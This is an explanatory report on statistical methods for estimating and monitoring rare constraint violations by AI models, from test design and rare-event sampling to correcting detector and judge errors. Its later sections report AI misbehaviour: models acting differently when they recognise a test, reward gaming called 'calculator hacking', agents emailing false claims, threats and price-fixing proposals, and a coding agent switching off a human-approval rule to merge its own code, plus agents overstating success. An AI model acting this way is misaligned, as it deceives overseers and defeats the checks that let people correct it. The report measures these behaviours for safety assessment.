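| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Constraint and version | The agent must not open files outside the project folder; rule version 2, unchanged during the test |
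| System and setting | Agent version 5, with its normal tools and filters; ordinary tasks, no attacker |
| Unit of exposure | One session |
| Exposure | 2,000 sessions: 400 tasks, five sessions each |
| Count | 30 sessions with a violation, across 16 tasks |
| Observed rate | 1.5% of sessions |
| Severity | 27 sessions opened harmless files; 3 opened stored passwords; none sent data outside |
| Dependence | ρ = 0.36 between sessions on the same task; design effect 2.4; effective sample size about 820 |
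| Detector | Automated log check, with human review of every flag; found 45 of 50 planted violations |
| Interval if sessions were independent | 1.0% to 2.1% (Clopper-Pearson, 95%, two-sided) |
| Interval allowing for dependence | 0.9% to 2.6% (generalised estimating equations, 95%, two-sided) |
| Looks and categories | One planned analysis; one constraint tested |
| Smallest fall a repeat test could detect | From 1.5% to about 0.3%, with 80% power (one-sided, 5%) |

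The wider interval comes from generalised estimating equations, a method that Kaur recommends alongside the beta-binomial model. This method measures how much the number of violations varies from task to task instead of assuming that sessions are independent. A company that set itself a 2.5% limit would pass using the narrower interval and fail using the wider one. Neither interval corrects for violations that the detector missed.

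The three sessions with passwords should have their own interval. Their rate is 0.15%, with a Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.03% to 0.44% if they were independent. If all three came from the same task, the company should also report that it has found one dangerous task rather than three separate failures.

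## Can tests predict how often violations will occur in deployment?

A test can measure a violation rate directly if violations are common enough to count. But estimating the rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 violations, which means about 10 million trials if the rate is one in 100,000, or 10⁻⁵. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites OpenAI's test of o1 on 100,000 synthetic prompts. A deception monitor flagged 0.17% of the responses, or about 170, which is enough to estimate the rate fairly precisely. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, a test of that size would find one violation on average, but a chatbot that answers a billion requests a day would commit 10,000 violations a day.

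Many safety tests can't detect low rates because they take only one response to each request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6% with one response per request, but its figure with 10,000 was 64%, a difference between the models that the single-response test didn't show.

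Several methods estimate low rates from far fewer trials. Each makes up for the missing trials with an assumption about the system.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes violations more common, counts them, and corrects the count. The tester draws n responses from a modified model, called the proposal, which produces harmful responses more often than the original. Let p(y) be the probability that the original model writes response y, and q(y) the probability that the proposal writes it. Each harmful response gets the weight p(y)/q(y), and

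estimated rate = (total weight of the harmful responses) / n

Suppose that a model can give two harmful responses to a request, A and B, and that the tester draws 1,000 responses from a proposal that gives each of them 10% of the time:

| Response | Chance from the original | Chance from the proposal | Weight | Expected count | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.009% | 10% | 0.0009 | 100 | 0.09 |
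| B | 0.001% | 10% | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 |

The total weight is 0.1, so the estimated rate is 0.1/1,000, or 0.01%, which is correct. The standard error is about 8.5% of the rate. Direct sampling would need about 1.4 million responses to be as precise.

The method is correct on average if the proposal can produce every harmful response that the original can. But an estimate from a single test can be far off if the proposal produces some of them too rarely. Suppose there is also a harmful response C, with a probability of 0.01% from the original and 0.001% from the proposal. The true rate is now 0.02%. About 99% of tests with 1,000 samples will never produce C. Their estimates will be about half the true rate, and a tester who sees only A and B will have no sign that anything is missing. In nearly all of the other tests, C appears once, with a weight of 10, and the estimate is about 50 times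 the true rate.

Angell and colleagues built their proposals by activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations while it writes. They calculated the vector from the difference between the model's average activations on unsafe and safe examples. They used the steered model only for measurement, and the weights correct for the steering. Stronger steering produces harmful responses more often, but those responses are less like the original model's, which makes the weights more uneven. They therefore blended the steered model with the original, or switched back to the original partway through a response. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

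With 1,000 samples per request, their estimates generally agreed with direct estimates from 10,000 samples. They report that 500 samples can be enough for rates around 10⁻⁴. However, the comparison excluded requests that produced no harmful response in 10,000 direct samples, so it provides little evidence of the method's accuracy for rates much below 10⁻⁴. The method estimated one model's rate for one request at 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too low for any feasible direct test to check.

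DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* applies importance sampling to physical systems, such as a car that must brake safely behind another. The testers train a simple statistical model to find the conditions where failure is likely, then draw some test cases from those conditions and the rest from normal operation. If half the cases come from normal operation, no weight can exceed 2. This mixture would reduce the weight of response C in the example from 10 to about 1.8, so a single appearance would distort the estimate much less. However, most tests of 1,000 samples would still miss response C. Limiting the weights also makes it easier to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, which DNV does at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%.

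A tester can also find rare responses without building an unsafe model. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) start with an ordinary response, cut it at a random point and let the model rewrite the rest. They accept or reject each rewrite by a rule that favours the rare property, then reweight the results. They tried this on a very small model that writes children's stories, looking for stories that were unusually hard to read. This test doesn't show how well the method would estimate safety violations in a large model.

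### Estimating in stages

A very unlikely event may be the last in a series of moderately unlikely ones. If a system gets close to failure in 10% of trials, gets closer still in 10% of those, and so on through five stages, the probability of reaching the last stage is 0.1⁵, or 10⁻⁵. Engineers have used this idea for over two decades to estimate how often structures fail. For nested events F₁ to F_L, where F_L is the failure itself,

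P(failure) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F_L given F_L₋₁)

The tester scores each sample by how close it came to failure and sets a threshold that the top 10% exceed. The tester then makes small random changes to those top samples and keeps only the new samples that exceed the threshold. These steps are repeated with higher thresholds until the threshold reaches the point of failure. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, calculate that with 20,000 samples per stage, estimating a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ takes about 100,000 samples in total, compared with 10 million for direct sampling.

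The score has to rise as failure gets nearer. An engineer can measure the load on a bridge, but there is no obvious way to measure how close a chatbot is to giving a harmful answer. SCARCE scores each sample by where it lies in a neural network's internal representation, relative to known failures and known normal cases. This works only if the two groups occupy different regions.

The region that the score picks out won't match the true violations exactly, so Wang and colleagues correct for the mismatch in their chatbot experiment:

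violation rate = (rate of reaching the region) × precision / recall

Precision is the share of samples in the region that are real violations, and recall is the share of real violations that fall in the region. If samples fall in the region at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, with a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%, the estimated violation rate is 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. Measuring both requires labelled examples of real violations.

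Wang and colleagues first tested SCARCE on a program that reads handwritten digits and sometimes misreads them after small changes to the image. Direct sampling gave an average failure rate of 0.403%. Five versions of SCARCE gave between 0.402% and 0.403%, while an older staged method gave 0.96%. These failures are common enough to measure directly, so the experiment is good evidence that SCARCE is accurate here, but only weak evidence that it works on rare failures.

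In the chatbot experiment, SCARCE estimated how often automated attacks would get past the safety training of Llama-3.1-8B. The average error was 2.6% of the reference rate, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time. To turn them into rare events, Wang and colleagues assumed that attackers make up a small share of users and multiplied the success rate by that share. The resulting rate is 5 to 25 per 100,000 if one user in 1,000 is an attacker, and ten times higher if one in 100 is. SCARCE can't be used to determine which share is right.

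### Measuring a failure after making it common

Safety training lowers the rate of a violation, sometimes so far that developers can't measure whether the training worked. Reichherzer and colleagues use the training itself to solve this problem. Their main example is Qwen3-8B, a model they trained further to write code that compares passwords safely. Unsafe code takes a slightly different time depending on how much of the password is correct, which can leak information. Neither the original model nor the retrained one typically made this mistake even once in 2,000 attempts. Direct sampling took a few hundred thousand attempts to show which model was safer.

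Their method, ALE, compares the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) before and after the retraining. It then reverses the change and exaggerates it:

log p_α = log p_original + α × (log p_original − log p_retrained) − a constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula gives the retrained model when α is −1 and the original model when α is 0. Positive values move away from the original in the direction opposite to the retraining, which makes the failure more common.

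The tester must next choose how far to amplify. Over some range of α, the logarithm of the failure rate follows roughly a straight line, but with too much amplification nearly every response fails and the line bends. ALE estimates where the straight part ends by measuring how much the amplified model's output differs from the original's, which doesn't require checking any responses for failures.

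The tester then checks about 1,000 responses at the chosen setting, α*. They give a failure rate, P*, and a slope, s, for the line. The slope is the average rate at which the log-probability of the failing responses changes with α, and the tester can calculate it from the token probabilities. The estimated rate at any other setting β is

P(β) = P* × e^((β − α*) × s)

In the password example, 124 of 1,024 responses failed at an α of 4.5, a rate of 12.1%. Suppose the slope were 1.8. The retrained model is at an α of −1, which is 5.5 steps away, so its estimated failure rate would be 12.1% × e^(−9.9), or about 6 in a million. If the slope were 10% smaller, the estimate would be 2.7 times higher. Over this distance, small errors in the slope or any bend in the line can change the estimate a lot.

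Reichherzer and colleagues also directly measured 41 of the failure rates that ALE estimated, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured rate. The lowest of these rates were a few in 100,000. Importance sampling was usually more accurate than ALE when failures took a single form, as they did in short pieces of code. It did much worse when amplification produced different failures from those of the retrained model. In one task, the amplified samples contained none of the programs that had failed in direct sampling, and two importance-sampling estimates were 60 to 80 times too low, while ALE's estimate was 31% too high. ALE relies on the slope, so it doesn't need samples of each kind of failure, but some of its estimates were also far off, one by a factor of eight.

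An auditor who hasn't measured the rate directly can't know whether the amplified failures cover the real ones. The auditor can compare ALE's estimate with an importance-sampling estimate from the same responses. The two rest on different assumptions, so a large gap between them suggests that at least one is unreliable. The evidence is also limited to one model and short programs. ALE needs the token probabilities of both versions of a model, and Angell and colleagues' method needs the model's weights, so outsiders could not use either on a commercial model without the developer's help.

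### From a small test to a large number of requests

The methods so far estimate how often violations happen on inputs the tester already has. A deployed system receives many more inputs than any test contains, and some of them may be much riskier. Even harmless changes in wording can raise the risk. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to get around the safety training. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised the estimated chance that Llama-3.1-8B would answer harmfully from about one in 8 million to 28%.

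Extreme-value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from shorter records, offers a way to estimate the worst case. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply it to AI. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability p that the prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). Let S(τ) be the share of prompts with a score above τ. For many distributions, the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

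ln S(τ) ≈ aτ + b

They fit the line to the ten highest scores. The score that one prompt in n should exceed is then −(ln n + b)/a.

On this scale, a straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose a test has 999 prompts, for which the highest probability is 0.001 and the tenth highest is 0.0001. The method estimates that one prompt in 1,000 exceeds the former and one in 100 exceeds the latter. Their base-10 logarithms are −3 and −4, so (using only these two points) the factor is 0.75:

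| Number of prompts | Logarithm of the highest probability | Forecast of the highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.27 | 5.4% |

The developer never saw a prompt with more than a 0.1% chance of causing a violation, but among a million prompts, it should expect to see one with about a 5% chance.

Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts were often accurate, but warned that a forecast based on ten scores is sensitive to chance and that a test may be too small to show the shape of the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a case where the method did poorly. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and defined the risk as the probability that a model begins its response with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven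 models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low, even though it extrapolated only from 250 prompts to 2,050.

### What can be proved

Apart from DNV's upper bound, none of these estimates comes with a guarantee that the true rate is low. Nazeri and colleagues can prove only a lower bound on a model's violation rate on a single prompt. They treat the possible responses as a tree that branches at every token. A program explores the branches that seem most likely to lead to harm and adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful responses it finds. Any harmful responses it misses could only increase the total, so the true probability is at least as high as the sum. Steering directions guide the search, but the bound is still correct if they point the wrong way.

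In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, direct sampling found no harmful responses to a prompt, giving a Clopper-Pearson interval of zero to 5.2% for the probability of one. With the same amount of computation, the tree search established a lower bound of 4.25 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 2.4 million, so the model can answer the prompt harmfully. The upper bound still comes from direct sampling and is more than 100,000 times the lower bound. Bringing it down to the same figure would take nearly 9 million sampled responses without a violation.

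SCARCE also has a guarantee that puts a lower limit on the true rate. If the estimate for each stage is not too high on average, the final estimate has at most a 5% chance of being more than 20 times the true rate. An estimate of 10⁻⁴ therefore supports the claim that the true rate is at least 5 × 10⁻⁶. The guarantee gives no upper limit, so a developer can't use it to show that a system is safe.

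| Method | What it provides | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Upper and lower bounds at a stated confidence | Trials are independent |
| Tree search | A certain lower bound for one prompt | The judge of harm is correct |
| Importance sampling | An estimate, with an upper bound at a stated confidence if the weights are limited | For the estimate, the proposal produces the important violations often enough; for the bound, trials are independent |
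| Staged estimation | An estimate, with a lower bound at a stated confidence | The score rises as failure gets nearer |
| ALE | An estimate | The log failure rate follows a straight line back to the original |
| Extreme-value forecast | An estimate of the worst case among many prompts | The line continues, and the test includes the riskiest kinds of prompt |

### When the test differs from real use

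Every method in the table describes the inputs the tester chose or sampled. Suppose a developer runs 30,000 trials without a violation, which by the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.01% on the violation rate. If 1% of real requests are of a kind the test didn't include, the bound doesn't cover them, and the system could violate the constraint on every one. The developer therefore knows only that the rate in real use is below about 1.01%.

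The test rate is more informative about real use if the developer can show how the test inputs relate to real ones. If no input is more than w times as common in real use as in the test, and the system responds to each input the same way in both, the real rate is at most w times the test rate. If w is 5, the bound of 0.01% on the test rate becomes a bound of 0.05% on the real rate.

A developer who knows the mix of requests in real use can also reweight the test results to match it. Suppose half the test requests are about programming, with a violation rate of 0.1%, and half are about medicine, with a rate of 0.5%. The overall test rate is 0.3%. If 90% of real requests are about programming, the expected rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 0.5%, or 0.14%. This works only if the medical requests in the test resemble real ones, and Angell and colleagues' rewordings suggest that even small differences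 can matter. Similarly, DNV says its upper bounds hold only if the testers have correctly described normal operating conditions.

### Kinds of failure that the test never contained

Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a chatbot that is likely to comply with one harmful prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while a deployment with 10 billion would contain about 100. Reweighting can't help, because the test has no results for that kind of prompt.

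Their analysis of extreme-value forecasts shows why this is hard to notice. With the standard method, chance errors tend to make the forecast too high, which an earlier version of the paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, describes as the favourable direction for safety. Leaving a rare kind of high-risk input out of the test lowers the forecast instead. The missing inputs don't affect the test scores, which may still lie on a perfectly straight line, so a good fit is not evidence that the test includes every important kind of input.

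Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large set that stands in for deployment, and train the model to reduce the error when the small set is used to forecast the large one. An extra rule blocks any change that would make the forecast more accurate by making the model riskier. The training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model must keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simulated grid with rare traps. It is less clear how much the training would help with dangers that are also absent from the training inputs.

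A developer can at least estimate the chance that the next session will contain a type of violation the test didn't find. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed, uses the number of types seen exactly once. Suppose a test of 10,000 sessions finds 12 types of violation, five of which appear only once. The chance of a new type in the next session is then about 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%. If every type had appeared many times, the estimate would be close to zero.

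The answer depends on how finely the developer divides violations into types. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) treats two failures as different types if preventing one would not catch the other, which is a useful rule. The Good–Turing estimate also assumes that the next session comes from the same source as the test sessions. It can therefore indicate rare types within the test's range, but not types that only real users would trigger.

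### Attackers who adapt

A new attack can raise the violation rate in deployment even if the model stays the same. Suppose a chatbot's violation rate on normal requests is about one in 8 million, and somebody publishes a wording that causes a violation 28% of the time. If one request in 10,000 uses that wording, the overall rate rises to about 2.8 per 100,000, more than 200 times the original rate.

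An estimate based on one method of attack may not hold for another. Wang and colleagues calibrated SCARCE using one style of automated attack and then applied it to a different style. The average error was about 42%, and it fell to 2.9% after they remeasured precision and recall on examples of the new attack. A 42% error is small for rare-event estimation, but both attack methods were already published. Someone trying to defeat a particular safeguard could cause a much larger error, and a developer can't recalibrate for an attack that nobody has seen yet.

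For this reason, a rate such as "one violation per million requests" is more meaningful for ordinary use than for attacks. A developer can still report how often a specified attack succeeded within a given number of tries, which is a narrower claim.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it infers that it is in a test. Let a be the share of test trials that the model recognises, r₁ its violation rate in those trials, and r₀ its rate in the others. Then

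test rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀

Suppose a model recognises 80% of the trials as tests and never violates the constraint in them, but violates it in 1% of the rest. Its violation rate in testing is 0.2%. If it never mistakes deployment for a test, its rate there is 1%, five times as high.

If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, the trials it recognises provide no information about its behaviour elsewhere. If it recognised 80% of 3,000 clean trials, only 600 count, and the 95% upper bound on its violation rate when it doesn't recognise a test is 0.5% rather than 0.1%. Running more trials of the same kind reduces the bound only slowly, and if the model recognises every trial, the test provides no information about how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. The rare-event methods have the same problem, because they can give a precise estimate of the violation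 rate in tests even when the rate in deployment is different.

Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer. In Anthropic's security tests, a model twice continued its attack on a real company after reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise. Its belief that it was in a test may have made a violation more likely.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared how often OpenAI's models showed signs of thinking they were being evaluated. The rate was much higher in traditional safety tests than in real use. In tests built from real conversations, it was close to the rate in real use. This supports building tests from real inputs, but it doesn't rule out differences in behaviour between these tests and real use, since a model could recognise a test without showing any sign of it.

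### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI also made a rare direct comparison of predicted and observed violation rates. They took users' conversations with one model, deleted everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had the next model write the reply. Automated graders labelled the replies, and the share with a violation became the forecast for the new model. After its release, the researchers applied the same graders to its real conversations. Grader errors may affect both rates, so the comparison tests how well this method predicts what the graders will flag.

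The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving users about tool use. The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but made the comparison for earlier models afterwards.

Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, the logarithms of the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91. Even a crude forecast would correlate well, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. A stricter test is to compare the predictions with the assumption that each rate will stay the same as it was for the previous model. Replay was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was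 no better, although the researchers had predicted that it would be.

Replay was more useful when rates changed. It beat the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Across the models, it predicted the direction of such changes correctly 84% of the time. The company's usual alternative, a set of prompts that had caused trouble in the past, covers only some categories. On those, it got the direction right 54% of the time, compared with 92% for replay. Difficult prompts are good for finding weaknesses, but a model's score on them apparently predicts poorly whether ordinary users will see more or fewer violations.

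The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a way of getting credit in training without doing the task as intended. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the observed rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. A perfectly realistic replay would have reproduced the observed rates, so any gap had to come from the simulated environment rather than from a change in what users asked. Flaws in the environment accounted for most of the largest errors, and without those flaws the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

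Better engineering may therefore improve the forecasts, especially for agents. When a model asks to open a file or search the web, the replay has to supply a realistic result, but the file may have changed since the original conversation. Williams and colleagues had some success simulating the tools' responses. They replayed only one reply per conversation, so the method may also miss violations that develop as a user and a model react to each other.

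Replay can also find new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers show that a search through replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. But this works only if past users made the kind of request that triggers the problem. A new product has no past conversations, and a more capable model may attract requests that nobody made before. The study also left out business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files, so its forecasts don't cover them.

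Violation rates often varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI also changed the models' instructions. A single-number forecast can't capture this variation, but Williams and colleagues suggest that using the most recent conversations may reduce the error.

Independent researchers rarely have access to a company's records. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found the predictions weaker but still informative. An outside auditor could therefore make a rough forecast, though the users in a public collection may differ from a particular product's users.

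Replay is also a form of direct sampling, so measuring very rare violations takes a very large number of conversations. A developer would need to replay about 100,000 conversations without a violation to rule out a rate of 0.003%, roughly the lowest rate at which the OpenAI team expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour. For rarer violations, a developer could use importance sampling to estimate the chance of a harmful reply to each input from real conversations. Angell and colleagues suggest something similar for future work. The estimates would still depend on whether the proposal model produces the right kinds of failure, and for most ordinary conversations the probabilities would be far too low to check by direct sampling.

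## How far can violation counts from deployed systems be trusted?

Once people are using a system, its developer can count violations instead of predicting them. But nobody can read millions of sessions, so developers use a detector, a program (often another AI model) that reads each session and flags those that seem to contain a violation, and then count the flags. Earlier calculations assumed a perfect detector. With an imperfect one, the count can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

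### How detector errors distort a count

Besides missing real violations, which lowers its sensitivity, a detector can flag acceptable behaviour. Its specificity is the share of acceptable sessions that it leaves unflagged. If a share p of sessions contain a violation, then

flagged rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first term covers the real violations that the detector finds, and the second covers its false alarms.

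Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, and the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Ten million sessions would contain 1,000 violations, and the detector would flag 900 of them. It would also flag 9,999 of the 9,999,000 sessions without a violation. Only about 8% of the 10,899 flagged sessions would contain a violation, and the flagged rate would be almost 11 times the violation rate.

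Bayes' rule explains why most flags from such an accurate detector are false. A flag is 900 times as likely in a session with a violation as in one without (0.9 divided by 0.001), which is strong evidence. But the odds of a violation were 1 to 9,999 before the flag, so they are only about 1 to 11 after it. If the agent broke the rule in one session out of ten, 99% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

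A developer might add a second detector with the same accuracy. The effect depends on how the developer combines them:

| A session counts if | Real violations counted, of 1,000 | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first detector flags it | 900 | 9,999 | 8.3% |
| Either detector flags it | 990 | 19,988 | 4.7% |
| Both detectors flag it | 810 | 10 | 98.8% |

Requiring both detectors to agree removes nearly all the false alarms but almost doubles the number of missed violations. The table also assumes that the detectors' errors are independent. Two AI models trained on similar text may well miss the same violations, in which case the second detector adds less than these figures suggest.

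### Correcting the count

We can rearrange the formula to get the violation rate from the flagged rate. Epidemiologists use the result to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and they call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

violation rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the flagged rate is 0.10899%. Subtracting the false-alarm rate of 0.1% leaves 0.00899%, and dividing by 0.899 gives 0.01%, the correct answer.

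The correction works well for common violations but badly for rare ones, where it subtracts one small number from another of nearly the same size. Suppose the true violation rate is 0.01% and the specificity is 99.90%. If the developer believes the specificity is 99.91%, the estimated violation rate is 0.021%, more than double the true one. If the developer believes it is 99.89%, the estimate is slightly below zero. The same errors would hardly matter if the violation rate were 10%. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 0.01 percentage points takes nearly 400,000 sessions already confirmed to be acceptable, and even that is not precise enough for a violation rate of 0.01%.

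Chance adds to the problem. In 100,000 sessions, the agent would commit 10 violations on average, and the detector would raise about 109 flags, give or take 10. About 18% of the time, it would raise fewer than 100 flags, making the estimated number of violations negative, even if the developer knew the sensitivity and specificity exactly.

An error about a detector's sensitivity multiplies the estimated violation rate rather than shifting it. A developer who believes that a detector finds 90% of violations when it finds 45% will report half the true rate, whether violations are rare or common.

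The usual remedy for false alarms is to have people check the flags. If they check all 10,899 and judge each one correctly, the developer has 900 confirmed violations and needs only to divide by the sensitivity, which gives 1,000. The earlier example report on a coding agent took this approach. Reviewers confirmed violations in 1.5% of sessions, and the detector had found 45 of 50 planted violations, so the corrected rate is 1.5% divided by 0.9, or 1.7%. But finding 45 of 50 is consistent with a sensitivity anywhere from 78% to 97%. Even if the 1.5% were exact, the corrected rate could be between about 1.6% and 1.9%. A larger worry is that the planted violations may have been easier to spot than real ones.

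Comparing two versions of a system is easier than measuring either one. If the same detector reads both and is equally accurate on both, its false-alarm rate nearly cancels out, and

difference in flagged rates = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × difference in violation rates

Suppose the flagged rate falls from 0.150% to 0.109% when a developer releases a new version. If the detector is equally accurate on both versions, the violation rate has fallen by about 0.046 percentage points, and a small error in the assumed specificity barely changes that figure. But if the new version explains itself less openly than the old one, the detector may flag it less often even though it breaks the rule just as frequently.

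### What the unflagged sessions may contain

Checking the detector's flags does not reveal the violations it missed. Someone has to read unflagged sessions to find those.

Suppose reviewers audit 3,000 unflagged sessions, chosen at random from roughly 10 million, and find no violations. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate in unflagged sessions is 0.1%, or about 10,000 sessions. The detector found 900 violations. If it missed 10,000 more, which the audit can't rule out, its sensitivity would be about 8%.

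| Unflagged sessions audited, with no violation found | Upper bound on missed violations in 10 million |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 100 |

These bounds assume that the reviewers would recognise every violation they read. If they would recognise only 80%, each bound rises by a quarter.

Most detectors give each session a suspicion score and flag those above a cutoff, so we might expect missed violations to score just below it. A developer could audit 1,500 of the 100,000 unflagged sessions with the highest scores and 1,500 of the remaining 9.9 million. If the first sample contains three violations, there are probably about 200 among those 100,000 sessions, an estimate that a purely random audit would almost certainly not have provided. But if the second sample contains none, the upper bound for the remaining sessions is 0.2%, or 19,800 missed violations, about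 twice the bound from the random audit. The targeted audit helps if the detector's scores are roughly right, but not with violations that score as low as ordinary sessions.

Some failures escape every check an organisation has. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classified 36 publicly documented failures of automated systems by how they came to light, and judged 53% of them to be silent, meaning that monitoring raised no alert. One example is Horizon, the accounting system of the UK Post Office. Auditors examined its output but accepted it as true, and prosecutors wrongly charged more than 700 people who ran local branches. The 53% figure comes from a small collection by a single researcher, who counts one whole class of failure as silent by definition. The collection also can't include silent failures that nobody has ever noticed, so the true share could be higher.

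### When the rate depends on the judge

Some detectors are language models that apply written criteria, which researchers call judges. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of judge can matter in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*. They studied a simulation in which AI agents built on 13 models run competing vending-machine businesses for a year and can email one another. The agents sent 2,583 emails in 20 runs. The researchers counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to fix prices.

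Three models judged the same emails using the same instructions:

| An email counts if | Share of emails |
|---|---|
| All three judges flag it | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra flags it | 10.4% |
| At least two judges flag it | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash flags it | 11.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, the main judge, flags it | 12.6% |
| Any judge flags it | 16.6% |

The judges agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, but this overstates their reliability because most emails were plainly innocent and easy to agree on. Of the 428 emails that at least one judge flagged, all three flagged only 192. Most disagreements arose because one judge missed a claim that could be checked, not because the judges had different ideas of what counts as misaligned.

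Comparisons between models were more reliable than the rates. The three judges ranked the 13 models in much the same order, as we would expect if error rates differ between judges but each judge's error rates are fairly similar across models. We should still be cautious about the rankings, because one model sent only 21 emails.

To test the main judge's accuracy, one of the researchers labelled 50 emails by hand. The judge correctly classified 4 of the 7 misaligned emails (a sensitivity of 57.1%) and 42 of the 43 others (a specificity of 97.7%). With only seven misaligned emails, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 18% to 90%. Correcting for the judge's errors with the Rogan-Gladen formula raises the estimated rate from 12.6% to 18.7%, with a 95% interval from 6.7% to 55.7%. An upward correction is plausible, but the interval is so wide that the corrected figure is hardly usable.

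Li and colleagues present the 18.7% only as a check on one part of their method. Their final labels also depended on a program that compared the emails' factual claims with the simulator's records, and the 50-email test did not cover this step. They acknowledge that the researcher who labelled the emails had written the judges' instructions. The test therefore measures whether the judge agrees with that researcher, and a different expert might have labelled some of the emails differently.

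The same test offers rare evidence on whether judges miss the same violations. All three judges gave identical verdicts on the 50 emails, so they all missed the same three misaligned ones. Seven misaligned emails are too few for a firm conclusion, but if the judges' errors overlap this much, even the 16.6% flagged by at least one judge could be too low.

A judge can also miss a violation because it lacks the necessary information. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims, such as an agent saying it had paid when it had not. The researchers examined a small sample of the emails that only the record-checking program had caught, and in every case the text alone gave no sign that the claim was false. A company that monitors its agents' emails without access to its trading partners' accounts would miss such claims. The simulator kept no log of products transferred between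 agents, so the researchers think they undercounted false claims about those transfers.

How the researchers defined a violation mattered as much as who judged it. When they counted false claims only if the agent's recorded reasoning confirmed an intention to mislead, the rate fell from 12.6% to 7.5%. When they excluded all false claims, it fell to 4.4%. The 12.6% misalignment rate is therefore not a rate of deliberate deception, because many of the emails it counts may contain honest mistakes.

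### Sessions of real coding agents

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026) applied an AI judge to 8,600 sessions of real work, taken from a public dataset and the researchers' own use of coding agents. The judge found severe cases of weakened monitoring in 1.9% of the public sessions and severe cases of an agent overstating its success in 1.8%. In one case of weakened monitoring, an agent switched off the rule that a person must approve changes, merged its own code, and then switched the rule back on.

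The researchers designed the judge mainly to avoid false alarms. They tried their criteria on 100 random sessions, read the ones the judge marked severe, compared its verdicts with a small hand-labelled set, and revised the criteria. They then had a second model argue against each severe verdict and decide whether to overturn it. When a transcript left the severity unclear, the judge had to rate the case as not severe. These choices make the cases in the 1.9% more likely to be real, but they also make the judge more likely to have missed others. The researchers found it especially hard to detect deception by omission, such as an agent calling its work ready without mentioning that it had skipped a required review.

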